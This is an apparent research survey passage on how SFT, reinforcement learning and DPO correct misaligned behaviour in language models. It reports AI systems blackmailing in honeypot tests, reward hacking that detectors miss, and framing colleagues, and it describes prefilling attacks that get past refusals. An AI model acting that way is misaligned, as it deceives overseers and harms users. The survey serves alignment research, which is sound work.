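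Models that did well on the honeypots did not always behave well elsewhere. Anthropic also runs a broader automated assessment that covers many other kinds of situation. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misconduct in this assessment, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. The company's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the honeypot test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

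These comparisons are all between SFT datasets. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT mainly because it let them try many datasets quickly. They report that the same prompts had "similar effects" in RL with suitable rewards, but they give no figures, so their work does not show which method spreads a correction further.

### Teaching the principles before the behaviour

Anthropic also trained models on documents instead of conversations. This training uses the same next-token loss as SFT, but the text resembles pretraining material. It includes articles about Claude's constitution and stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The stories did not target the test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, followed by SFT on general chat, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the 22 per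 cent above, because they count only blackmail and the training started from a model without Claude's usual fine-tuning.

The format of the training data made a difference even when the content was the same. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the documents as questions and answers and trained separate models on this version. The models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it, although the advantage was small on open-ended questions about values. The new principles also spread incompletely. A model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

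The gains persisted through later RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and gave them all the same RL for harmlessness. Document training and good SFT data still led to better results after this RL. But the RL encouraged good conduct, as the earlier training had, so the experiment does not show whether the gains would survive RL that rewards misconduct.

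Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show the effect of the documents more clearly. They first trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical SFT on the preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese examples fitted both explanations, just as the card-game examples fitted two rules, and the documents determined which explanation the model learned.

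They then applied the method to agentic misconduct. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of termination can distort judgement. The SFT examples were single chat exchanges, while the test gave the model a company email account and let it discover that it might be replaced.

| Misalignment rate | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
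| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The test scenario was new to the models, but the documents had been written with its central temptation in mind, so the test required less generalisation than the one for Anthropic's stories. The advantage also shrank with more data. When Li, Wichers and colleagues used up to 80,000 SFT examples, SFT with written reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both approaches came close to zero.

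Another experiment compared a document of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policy to justify harm in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the subrules and 2 per cent with the explanations. Like most of Anthropic's experiments, these varied only the data and included no RL.

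### Reinforcement learning on chat prompts

A correction made with RL can also be limited to the kind of prompt used in training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to coding. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the researchers then tried to repair the model with RL from human feedback, in which a reward model stands in for human raters, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misconduct disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some agentic tests.

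The reward therefore corrected the behaviour, but the correction did not carry over to settings the prompts left out. Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4 was much the same. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether more varied RL prompts would help. They kept users' harmful requests unchanged but added tool definitions, which were never useful for the task, and more complicated system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). With these changes, conduct in the honeypots improved faster during training, even though none of the new prompts required the model to act on its own. The effect was small but statistically significant.

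MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a preventive measure called inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. If cheating is permitted, training on it should be less likely to teach the model to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules. Inoculation prompting during RL reduced the broader misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers also took existing episodes of cheating, rewrote the prompts to permit it and trained on the result with SFT. This did not prevent broader misconduct, especially on agentic tests. The two results are close to a direct comparison of RL and SFT, but the source of the responses changed along with the algorithm.

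Dubiński and colleagues isolated the effect of the source of the responses by using only SFT. They trained two copies of GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. One copy was trained on its own (on-policy) responses and the other on responses from Qwen3-32B. When asked general questions unrelated to trivia under the same system prompt, the copy trained on its own responses gave malicious or harmful answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for the other. On-policy data also reduced the spread in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. It therefore seems to limit the spread of a fault in some models, whichever algorithm is used, but cannot be relied on to do so.

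The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the original effect with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code. When the prompt described the loopholes and prohibited their use, all four models still learned to cheat in most runs. When information about the loopholes came only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

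Cheating led to broader misalignment much less reliably than it had in Anthropic's experiments. In the document setting, average misalignment scores were 10.0 and 12.8 per cent in two runs of the smaller Olmo model, and about 6 per cent in both runs of the larger one. Most of the increase came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so in up to 65 per cent of cases. The smaller model's score also drifted upwards in a control run without loopholes. Training on the documents alone had already raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before RL.

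The results may differ because of the models, the environments or the judge. Golechha and colleagues made the judge stricter after finding that the original one counted gibberish and confusion as misconduct. They did not test the repair with chat prompts, so the evidence that it leaves agentic misconduct in place so far comes only from Anthropic's model.

### How a narrow fault becomes a broad one

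The effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues found is a form of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. This matters for corrections because it shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's conduct well beyond that task.

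Both SFT and RL can spread misconduct beyond the subject a model was trained on. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on any one of these datasets, the model gave malicious or unethical responses to unrelated questions. They then used RL on a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Misconduct spread again, even though the reward was a single number and supplied no examples of malice. Because the two experiments used different models, they don't show which method spreads misconduct further.

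Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on versions of the models without safety training. With SFT, the results were similar to those for the ordinary models, but with RL, these versions became considerably more misaligned. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour has more influence when it trains on its own responses, as one would expect from how RL works.

To find out why the fault spreads, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. The original GPT-4o misbehaved when they increased this feature's activity, and the misaligned versions behaved better when they reduced it. They propose that training on wrong answers strengthens a character the model learned in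 pretraining, including that character's other habits. Anthropic's stories about admirable AI characters rely on much the same idea, but with a good character.

The kind of task affects how far misconduct spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained to give bad medical advice also gave bad financial advice, but it misbehaved less when asked to critique or summarise. Testing a model on new topics but not new tasks can therefore make a change look broader than it is.

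They also compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the responses and a teacher only scores the tokens. The teacher was misaligned, but the prompts were harmless. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 per cent to 57.6 per cent with SFT and 67.2 per cent with on-policy distillation. The result shows that a student can pick up a bad teacher's conduct without imitating its text, although on-policy distillation is not RL with a task reward. Filtering out the student's misaligned responses before each update did not prevent the transfer. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the rates were only about 25 per cent with either method, so the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of method.

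### Misconduct that appears late in training

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested when emergent misalignment appears. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from the general effects of fine-tuning. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in each of two runs. Askin and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on bad advice, so the effect may be rarer with insecure code.

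In the runs where misconduct appeared, the models had acquired on average 93 per cent of the trained skill by the last checkpoint before it became detectable. Developers could therefore often avoid it by stopping training early. Misconduct appeared late relative to learning the task, but this could still be early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly everything by step 8 of 40, and its conduct deteriorated soon afterwards. A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the control was not statistically significant, so there may have been small effects at checkpoints counted as safe. In a second set of experiments with medical data, it was harder to separate learning the task from the spread of misconduct.

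Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found no such gap. In most of their runs, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a model with the same loss but less misalignment. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured learning differently. A model may already write insecure code nearly every time while its loss continues to fall, as it assigns higher probability to the exact wording of its training examples. Both studies used only SFT, so they don't show whether misalignment also appears late under RL.

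### Re-alignment with a few examples

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues applied SFT to the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, and about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent, although health is unrelated to code. Correction spread just as broadly in Askin and colleagues' grid of topics and tasks, where good examples from almost any combination brought misconduct close to zero.

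The original fault was harder to correct than its side effects. The model re-aligned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one re-aligned on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another field mainly suppress the spread of the fault, while good examples from the same field do more to undo the original training.

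Part of the speed of re-alignment may come from superficial differences between good and bad examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated SFT on risky and safe financial advice in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good conduct, and later training on risky advice failed to undo it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid re-alignment disappeared, and training on risky advice could make the model misbehave again. They studied only one model, but their result is a good reason to match response lengths in similar experiments.

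Re-alignment can also fail in situations that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The model then behaved well on the standard questions, but when a system prompt required answers formatted as a Python string, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41 per cent of the total.

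These experiments may exaggerate how far an ordinary correction would spread. The models had behaved well before the researchers misaligned them, so the good examples only had to restore earlier conduct. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' original safety training may explain why good conduct returned more fully than bad conduct had spread. Claude 4, by contrast, had received little agentic safety training, and 10,000 examples of the right choice, in scenarios much like the test, lowered its misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent.

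## When does each method fail to reach the fault?

Re-alignment can be quick when a model used to behave well and can return to that behaviour. Other corrections fail even on the training prompts, for reasons that depend on the method. RL can strengthen a good response only if the model sometimes produces one. SFT doesn't need the model to produce good responses, but whoever writes the examples has to know what the fault looks like.

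### A planted fault with a known trigger

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to measure how well each method corrects it. They trained each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four fifths of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint could be grading code, a metadata field, a system note or the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Each training response to a hinted question began with ordinary reasoning, mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the hinted answer.

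The researchers then tried to correct the fault using 1,000 new questions with the same kinds of hint. For SFT, they supplied sound reasoning that ended in the correct answer. For GRPO, they sampled four responses to each question and gave a reward of 1 for the correct answer, −1 for the hinted one and −0.2 for anything else. They also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to make examples of the fault less probable.

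The exploit rate in the table is how often the hint makes the model switch to the wrong option on questions it gets right without a hint. Accuracy is measured on questions without hints. The figures for the corrected models are percentages averaged over three runs.

| | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 57.5 | 19.8 | 53.8 |
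| With the planted fault | 70.3 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 46.8 |
| SFT | 5.9 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| One epoch of SFT, then GRPO | 7.2 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 39.5 |

On the larger model, SFT and GRPO did about equally well. The gap between 5.9 and 6.6 per cent is about one question per run on the 200-question test. Both methods also left the model harder to mislead than it was before the fault was planted, when it followed a quarter of the false hints.

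On the smaller model, GRPO alone left the fault in place and nearly halved accuracy on ordinary questions. The fault was not especially hard to remove, since the same model's exploit rate fell from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent when the researchers later trained it with SFT on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints.

A low exploit rate does not by itself show that a method has corrected the fault. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-4B's exploit rate to 0.6 per cent by stopping the model from giving the hinted answer, but the model then answered only 0.7 per cent of the hinted questions correctly.

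SFT had nearly ideal data in this experiment. Its examples came from the same question set as the test, carried the same kinds of hint and always gave the correct answer. A developer who discovers flattery in a finished model seldom knows the trigger so exactly. The fault was also very simple, since the model was only choosing one letter instead of another. But GRPO's training used the same knowledge of the fault, because its reward depended on both the correct answer and the planted one. GRPO also ran at two and a half times SFT's learning rate, so an overly low learning rate does not explain its failure on Qwen3-4B.

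### Groups that teach nothing

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) works out how often this happens when responses simply succeed or fail. If a response is good with probability p, all G responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. Therefore

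chance that a group gives a signal = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Probability of a good response | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.09 | 31% | 53% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6% |

When p is small, the chance that a group gives a signal is roughly G × p. With groups of eight and p at 0.001, only about one group in 125 gives a signal. Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that most groups of eight give none once p falls below 0.083. The honest answer to the flawed business plan has a probability of 0.09, only just above that threshold.

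A group that contains a rare good response has a strong effect, but not strong enough to make up for the groups that contain none and so provide no training signal. At p = 0.001, the expected push on the good answer's logit is about 0.0026, compared with 0.999 under SFT.

Penalising the bad answer directly, without comparing it with others in a group, hardly helps. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, so if the bad answer has a probability of 0.999, a penalty of 1 lowers its logit by only 0.001.

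A KL penalty can work against the correction on prompts that provide no learning signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the updates. In a correction, the reference model for this penalty is usually the faulty model, so on such prompts the penalty pulls the model back towards the fault whenever training on other prompts has moved it away.

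Groups without a signal are common in ordinary RL too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them at 58.8 per cent of 16,882 training steps in a standard GRPO run on mathematics with groups of eight. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late in training. This count includes groups in which every answer was right, which should become more common as a model improves. When RL is used to correct a fault, the harmful case is a group in which every response shows the fault.

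### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

He et al. attribute GRPO's failure on Qwen3-4B to a lack of variety in the sampled responses. The row for SFT followed by GRPO supports this explanation, since after a single epoch of SFT the model produced enough good responses for GRPO to reinforce.

The average success rates do not explain why GRPO worked on one model and failed on the other. Before the correction, Qwen3-4B answered 9.7 per cent of hinted questions correctly and GPT-OSS-20B answered 14.0 per cent. If each model were equally likely to answer every question correctly, about a third of the groups of four would contain a right answer for Qwen3-4B and just under half for GPT-OSS-20B. That difference is modest, but the actual difference could be larger, because an average does not show how the right answers are spread across questions. For example, a model that always gets the same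 tenth of the questions right and the rest wrong averages 10 per cent, but none of its groups contains both right and wrong answers.

A missing signal also can't fully explain the result, because a model that received no signal would have stayed the same, and Qwen3-4B became much worse at ordinary questions. The reward of −0.2 may have contributed to this decline. Suppose three responses in a group give the hinted answer and the fourth gives another wrong answer or none. The fourth then has the highest reward in the group and an advantage of 1.73, so GRPO reinforces it. He et al. knew of this risk and discarded such responses when training with their own method, described below.

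Too much SFT can also leave GRPO without a signal to learn from. Aphale and Liu trained a three-billion-parameter coding model with SFT for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, then applied the same GRPO training to each version. The longest SFT raised the share of problems solved on a single attempt from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent. But after GRPO, the best chance of solving a problem within ten attempts was 0.81 for the version with the least SFT and 0.48 for the one with the most.

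Aphale and Liu explain this by saying that long SFT makes a model's attempts at a problem more alike. In one GRPO run, the single-attempt success rate of the most heavily trained version fell to 2 per cent. At that rate, about 85 per cent of groups of eight attempts give no signal. The lack of signal explains why the model struggled to recover better than it explains the fall, because the success rate had started well above that level. A DeepSeek coding model that solved 35 to 41 per cent of problems before GRPO did not decline in this way.

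A developer can check for the problem before starting RL by sampling many responses to each prompt and counting the good ones. A count of zero does not rule out a training signal. If none of 64 responses is good, the true probability of a good response could still be as high as 4.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, about three in ten groups of eight responses would include a good one and so give a signal.

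### Starting partway through a bad response

He et al. propose PEARL, a method that gives RL something to compare even when the model's fresh responses are all alike. They first collect bad responses from the faulty model. During training, they cut these off at a random point within the first 256 tokens and have the current model continue from there. The reward applies only to the continuation. For each question, the model generates one ordinary group of responses and two groups that start partway through a bad response.

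A model that has mostly stopped misbehaving rarely begins a bad response, so ordinary RL rarely trains it to abandon one. This idea comes from research on imitation learning.

Without prior SFT, PEARL reduced the exploit rate to 1.6 per cent on Qwen3-4B and 2.0 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B. It also kept accuracy on ordinary questions higher than any other correction. The comparison with GRPO is confounded because PEARL used up to three times as many responses and discarded those that GRPO scored at −0.2. Training from unfinished bad responses was not enough by itself. When He and colleagues used SFT to teach the models to continue from the same cut-off points with a good answer, exploit rates were 4.7 per cent on Qwen3-4B and 8.4 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B, slightly higher than with ordinary SFT.

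### A fault without a known trigger

RL did better than SFT when the researchers could not choose examples that targeted the fault. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment, with 29.5 per cent of its responses to eight open-ended questions judged misaligned. No particular cue triggered this behaviour, so to correct it they used 500 general safety questions, with example answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

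SFT on these answers lowered the misalignment rate to 3.8 per cent, still above the original model's 1.5 per cent. GRPO alone lowered it to 0.25 per cent and PEARL alone to 0.13 per cent. GRPO after a round of SFT averaged 3.2 per cent, but the runs varied widely.

This result fits the arithmetic, since the faulty model still answered well about seven times in ten. If it did the same on the training questions, most groups of four contained both good and bad responses. The reward was also a graded score rather than a pass or fail, so exact ties within a group were rarer. RL could therefore penalise whatever misconduct the model produced, while SFT could only imitate 500 good answers and rely on that training to generalise.

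GRPO had one unfair advantage, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied its rewards and judged the test. When He and colleagues checked the results with three other judges, the misalignment rate was between 4 and 12 per cent after SFT and between 0.5 and 3 per cent after SFT followed by GRPO, so the lead was not only due to using the same model for rewards and judging.

### How DPO's loss can fall while the bad answer stays on top

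Each DPO training pair supplies a good response, so the model does not need to produce one. DPO can still fail, because its loss depends on how much the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one has changed since training began, not on which response is now more likely.

Suppose a model flatters with probability 0.9999 and gives an honest answer with probability 0.0001. Training makes the honest answer a hundred times more likely, which raises its probability to 0.01. With β = 1, the DPO loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.010, and the pair's weight in the gradient is only 2 per cent of its initial value. Training on the pair is nearly complete as measured by the loss, but the model still flatters 99 times in 100.

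Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. A smaller β delays it. With β = 0.1, the loss in the example would be 0.49 and the push would still have 77 per cent of its initial strength. But real responses are long, so small per-token differences add up. If each token of a 100-token bad response is on average 1.65 times as likely as its counterpart in the good one, the two log-probabilities differ by 50. Even with β = 0.1, the push falls to about 1 per cent of its initial strength by the time the two responses are equally likely.

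Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the exact condition. Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the rejected response is than the preferred one in the reference model. The preferred response catches up only when

DPO loss on the pair ≤ −log s(βc)

In the business plan example, flattery starts out ten times as likely as honesty. For the two to become equally likely, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.585 with β = 0.1, or to 0.095 with β = 1.

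They also measured how often the order changes, using human preference data from Anthropic. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, fewer than a tenth of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Training had mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order. DPO may still change the model's behaviour, because a model may seldom write either response in a pair. The researchers do not recommend using the ranking to measure a model's quality.

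The loss can even fall while the good answer becomes less likely, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. Suppose the probability of the honest answer to the business plan drops from 0.09 to 0.045 and that of the flattering one from 0.90 to 0.09. The ratio of honest to flattering has risen fivefold, so with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.18. Yet some other answer, outside the pair, now has a probability of 0.865. When each answer has its own logit, DPO's first step cannot make the honest answer less likely, because it raises that answer's logit. In a real network the two responses share weights and often many words, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

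Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model already trained on preferences rated the rejected response as more likely in about 45 per cent of the pairs in a common preference dataset. They treat the reference model as neutral on such pairs, so that the training signal stays strong until the preferred response becomes the more likely one. On benchmarks of general helpfulness, the average relative improvement over DPO's scores was 41 per cent. They did not test the method on a planted fault.

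### Why DPO can still restore safety

DPO performed well in a study of safety training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made four safety-trained models unsafe by training them on answers to 390 harmful questions. They then tried to make two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, safe again, and tested the resulting models on 1,900 other harmful questions.

The researchers compared six methods. Four use the ordinary SFT loss and differ only in which small set of added weights they train. The best known of these is LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to each matrix. The other two are DPO and ORPO; ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. DPO restored safety best overall, but it reduced the models' general ability more than the other methods did. The exception was models that the researchers had made unsafe with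 LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory.

This seems to conflict with SFT's success against the planted hints and with the theory of DPO's failure, but differences between the tasks probably explain it. The SFT examples used against the hints always gave the right answer, whereas the preferred response in the safety data was only safer than the rejected one and might still be poor. SFT copies such a response in full, while DPO learns from the difference between the two responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues likewise suggest that imitation picks up the wording of the examples instead of the preference for safety behind them. Imitation could even do harm. Gemma had resisted most attempts to make it unsafe, but further training on the safety data with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made it less safe.

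The starting point may also have favoured DPO. These models had only recently stopped refusing harmful requests, so refusals may not have become very improbable, and DPO's loss works well when the bad response is only moderately more probable than the good one. This would fit the exception for LoRA, which needed as few as 13 examples to make most of the models unsafe and may have reduced the probability of refusals the most. But the study does not report the probabilities needed to check this.

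The test was also easier to pass, because any harmless response counted as a success, even one unlike either response in the training pair. If DPO lowers the probability of both of those responses, the model may count as safe even though it has become less useful, which could account for part of the loss in general ability.

The data again mattered as well as the method. A safety dataset with 950 pairs in 19 categories of harm worked better than one with 500 pairs in 10 categories. The kinds of harmful request that a model still answered after training depended mainly on the dataset. The comparison left out on-policy RL because of its cost, so it doesn't show how GRPO would have done on the same task.

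### Faults that the developer cannot fully see

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the fault and could measure it. In practice, a developer may know about some forms of a fault but not others. SFT may not correct the unknown forms, because its examples cover only the situations that someone thought to include. For example, the re-aligned GPT-4o model still misbehaved when asked for answers in Python format.

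RL seems better suited to unknown faults, since the model's own responses may reveal misconduct that nobody expected, but training discourages that misconduct only if the scorer detects it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that allowed several kinds of reward hacking, only some of which their detector could flag, and subtracted reward for each flagged attempt. The flagged kinds disappeared, but an unflagged kind that had been rare at the start grew to about a quarter of all attempts in the main experiment. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. In a set of smaller experiments, discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them also left the unflagged cheating uncorrected.

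This happens because an undetected hack earns full reward, so the group comparison gives it a positive advantage over honest failures and detected hacks. Each time the model produces one, training makes the next more likely. SFT on imperfectly filtered examples has a related but milder weakness. The model copies the bad examples the filter missed, but their share of a fixed dataset cannot grow during training.

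Ward and colleagues chose detectors with simple blind spots and tasks on which penalties would fail in this way, so their results show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does in practice. Their remedy leaves the reward unchanged and uses the detector to decide which weights to update. Flagged attempts change only a set of added weights, which the developer deletes after training. In the main experiment, this reduced all kinds of cheating to almost nothing.

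They also point out that a developer who used the same detector to test the penalised model might conclude that the model had stopped cheating. Correcting flattery carries the same risk if one reward model both supplies the training signal and scores the final test. If that reward model penalises gushing praise but misses subtler flattery, such as leaving out a plan's worst flaw, the model being trained can learn the subtler forms and still pass.

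## Is the corrected behaviour gone or only hidden?

A corrected model may pass its tests because the scorer misses some kinds of misconduct. Even a perfect scorer can judge only the responses given during the test. If a model stops flattering users in a test, training may have removed the tendency or only suppressed it. Most research on this question is about refusals of harmful requests, which are easier to count than flattery.

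### The first few tokens of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which refuse harmful requests, with the pretrained models behind them. They gave each pair the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

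Such a small change can be enough because a pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once one has been started. Pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. Safety training therefore mainly had to make the model start with a refusal. The chat version began 96 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

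The weakness appears when someone writes a different opening to the model's answer, which researchers call prefilling. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 continued with harmful content in 42 per cent of cases. Given 40 tokens, it did so in 57 per cent.

A correction for flattery could be shallow in the same way. Suppose a model opens its response to a bad poem with praise 90 per cent of the time, and goes on to flatter in 95 per cent of those responses. Training then cuts the probability of the opening to 0.1 per cent but does not change how the model continues after it. Responses that open with praise and go on to flatter fall from 86 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but if someone writes the opening for the model, it still flatters 95 per cent of the time.

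Developers usually train chat models with both SFT and RL from human feedback, so this comparison can't show which method made the correction shallow.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues blame the training data, which in both methods has few or no examples of recovering from a bad start. In SFT, nobody writes an example that starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses. In RL, the model writes its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never has a bad start to recover from. In the flattery example, the model opens with praise in 90 per cent of samples before training and 0.1 per cent afterwards, so it gets 900 times fewer chances to learn to recover from that opening.

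Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that applies even when the training data contains the whole refusal. Once a language model has begun a response, it tends to continue in the same way. SFT therefore pushes hard on the first word of a refusal but weakly on later words that the model already expects. The push is 0.99 for a first word with probability 0.01, compared with 0.05 for a later word with probability 0.95.

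They prove that later tokens contribute little to training under both SFT and DPO if the model is almost certain of each one. The two Llama models they measured were less certain. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the SFT push is still half its maximum. Some of that push may affect only the wording, because several words could continue the same refusal.

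On-policy RL needs a separate explanation, because its updates depend on the reward as well as on the probabilities. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, provides one. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Young proves that

gradient from position t = average, over the text so far, of the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of log π(token t | text so far)

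If every possible token at position t leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position receives no training signal. This is true of all later positions once the opening has determined whether a response will be harmful. If the opening only partly determines this, later positions still receive some signal, but it is weak wherever the choice of token makes little difference to the expected harm.

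In the flattery example, suppose 2 per cent of responses without a praising opening still flatter later on. Before training, the choice of opening accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in whether a response flatters, and all the remaining tokens together account for the other 36 per cent.

A KL penalty has a similar effect. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, two equally harmful responses with the same opening keep their relative probabilities because they have the same reward. If every continuation of a harmful opening is equally harmful, the ideal model therefore continues that opening exactly as the original model would. This argument also applies to DPO, which aims for the same solution, but the gradient formula does not, because it assumes responses sampled from the current model. Young does not analyse SFT.

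Young concludes that more data or better optimisation cannot deepen a correction under the usual objective. This holds when the model writes every response from the beginning. The paper, which reports no experiments, proposes adding a reward for recovering from harmful openings, so that training covers situations it ordinarily leaves out.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a single explanation for SFT, RL and DPO. They argue that the training signal weakens at later positions, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction. But they derive this from the likelihood loss alone, which doesn't show that the same holds for RL, where the advantage also determines the size and direction of each update.

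Their experiment is more informative than the derivation. As a safety-trained Llama model generated text, they lowered the score of each token that its pretrained version favoured more strongly than it did. When the model was given the first four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced harmful continuations from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. The adjustment amplifies the changes made by safety training, so the training had apparently pushed the model in the right direction just after the opening, but not far enough. Because only four tokens were supplied, the test provides little evidence about positions deep in a response.

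Preference training data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing a preferred response from a rejected one are often concentrated in the early tokens.

### Training a model to recover

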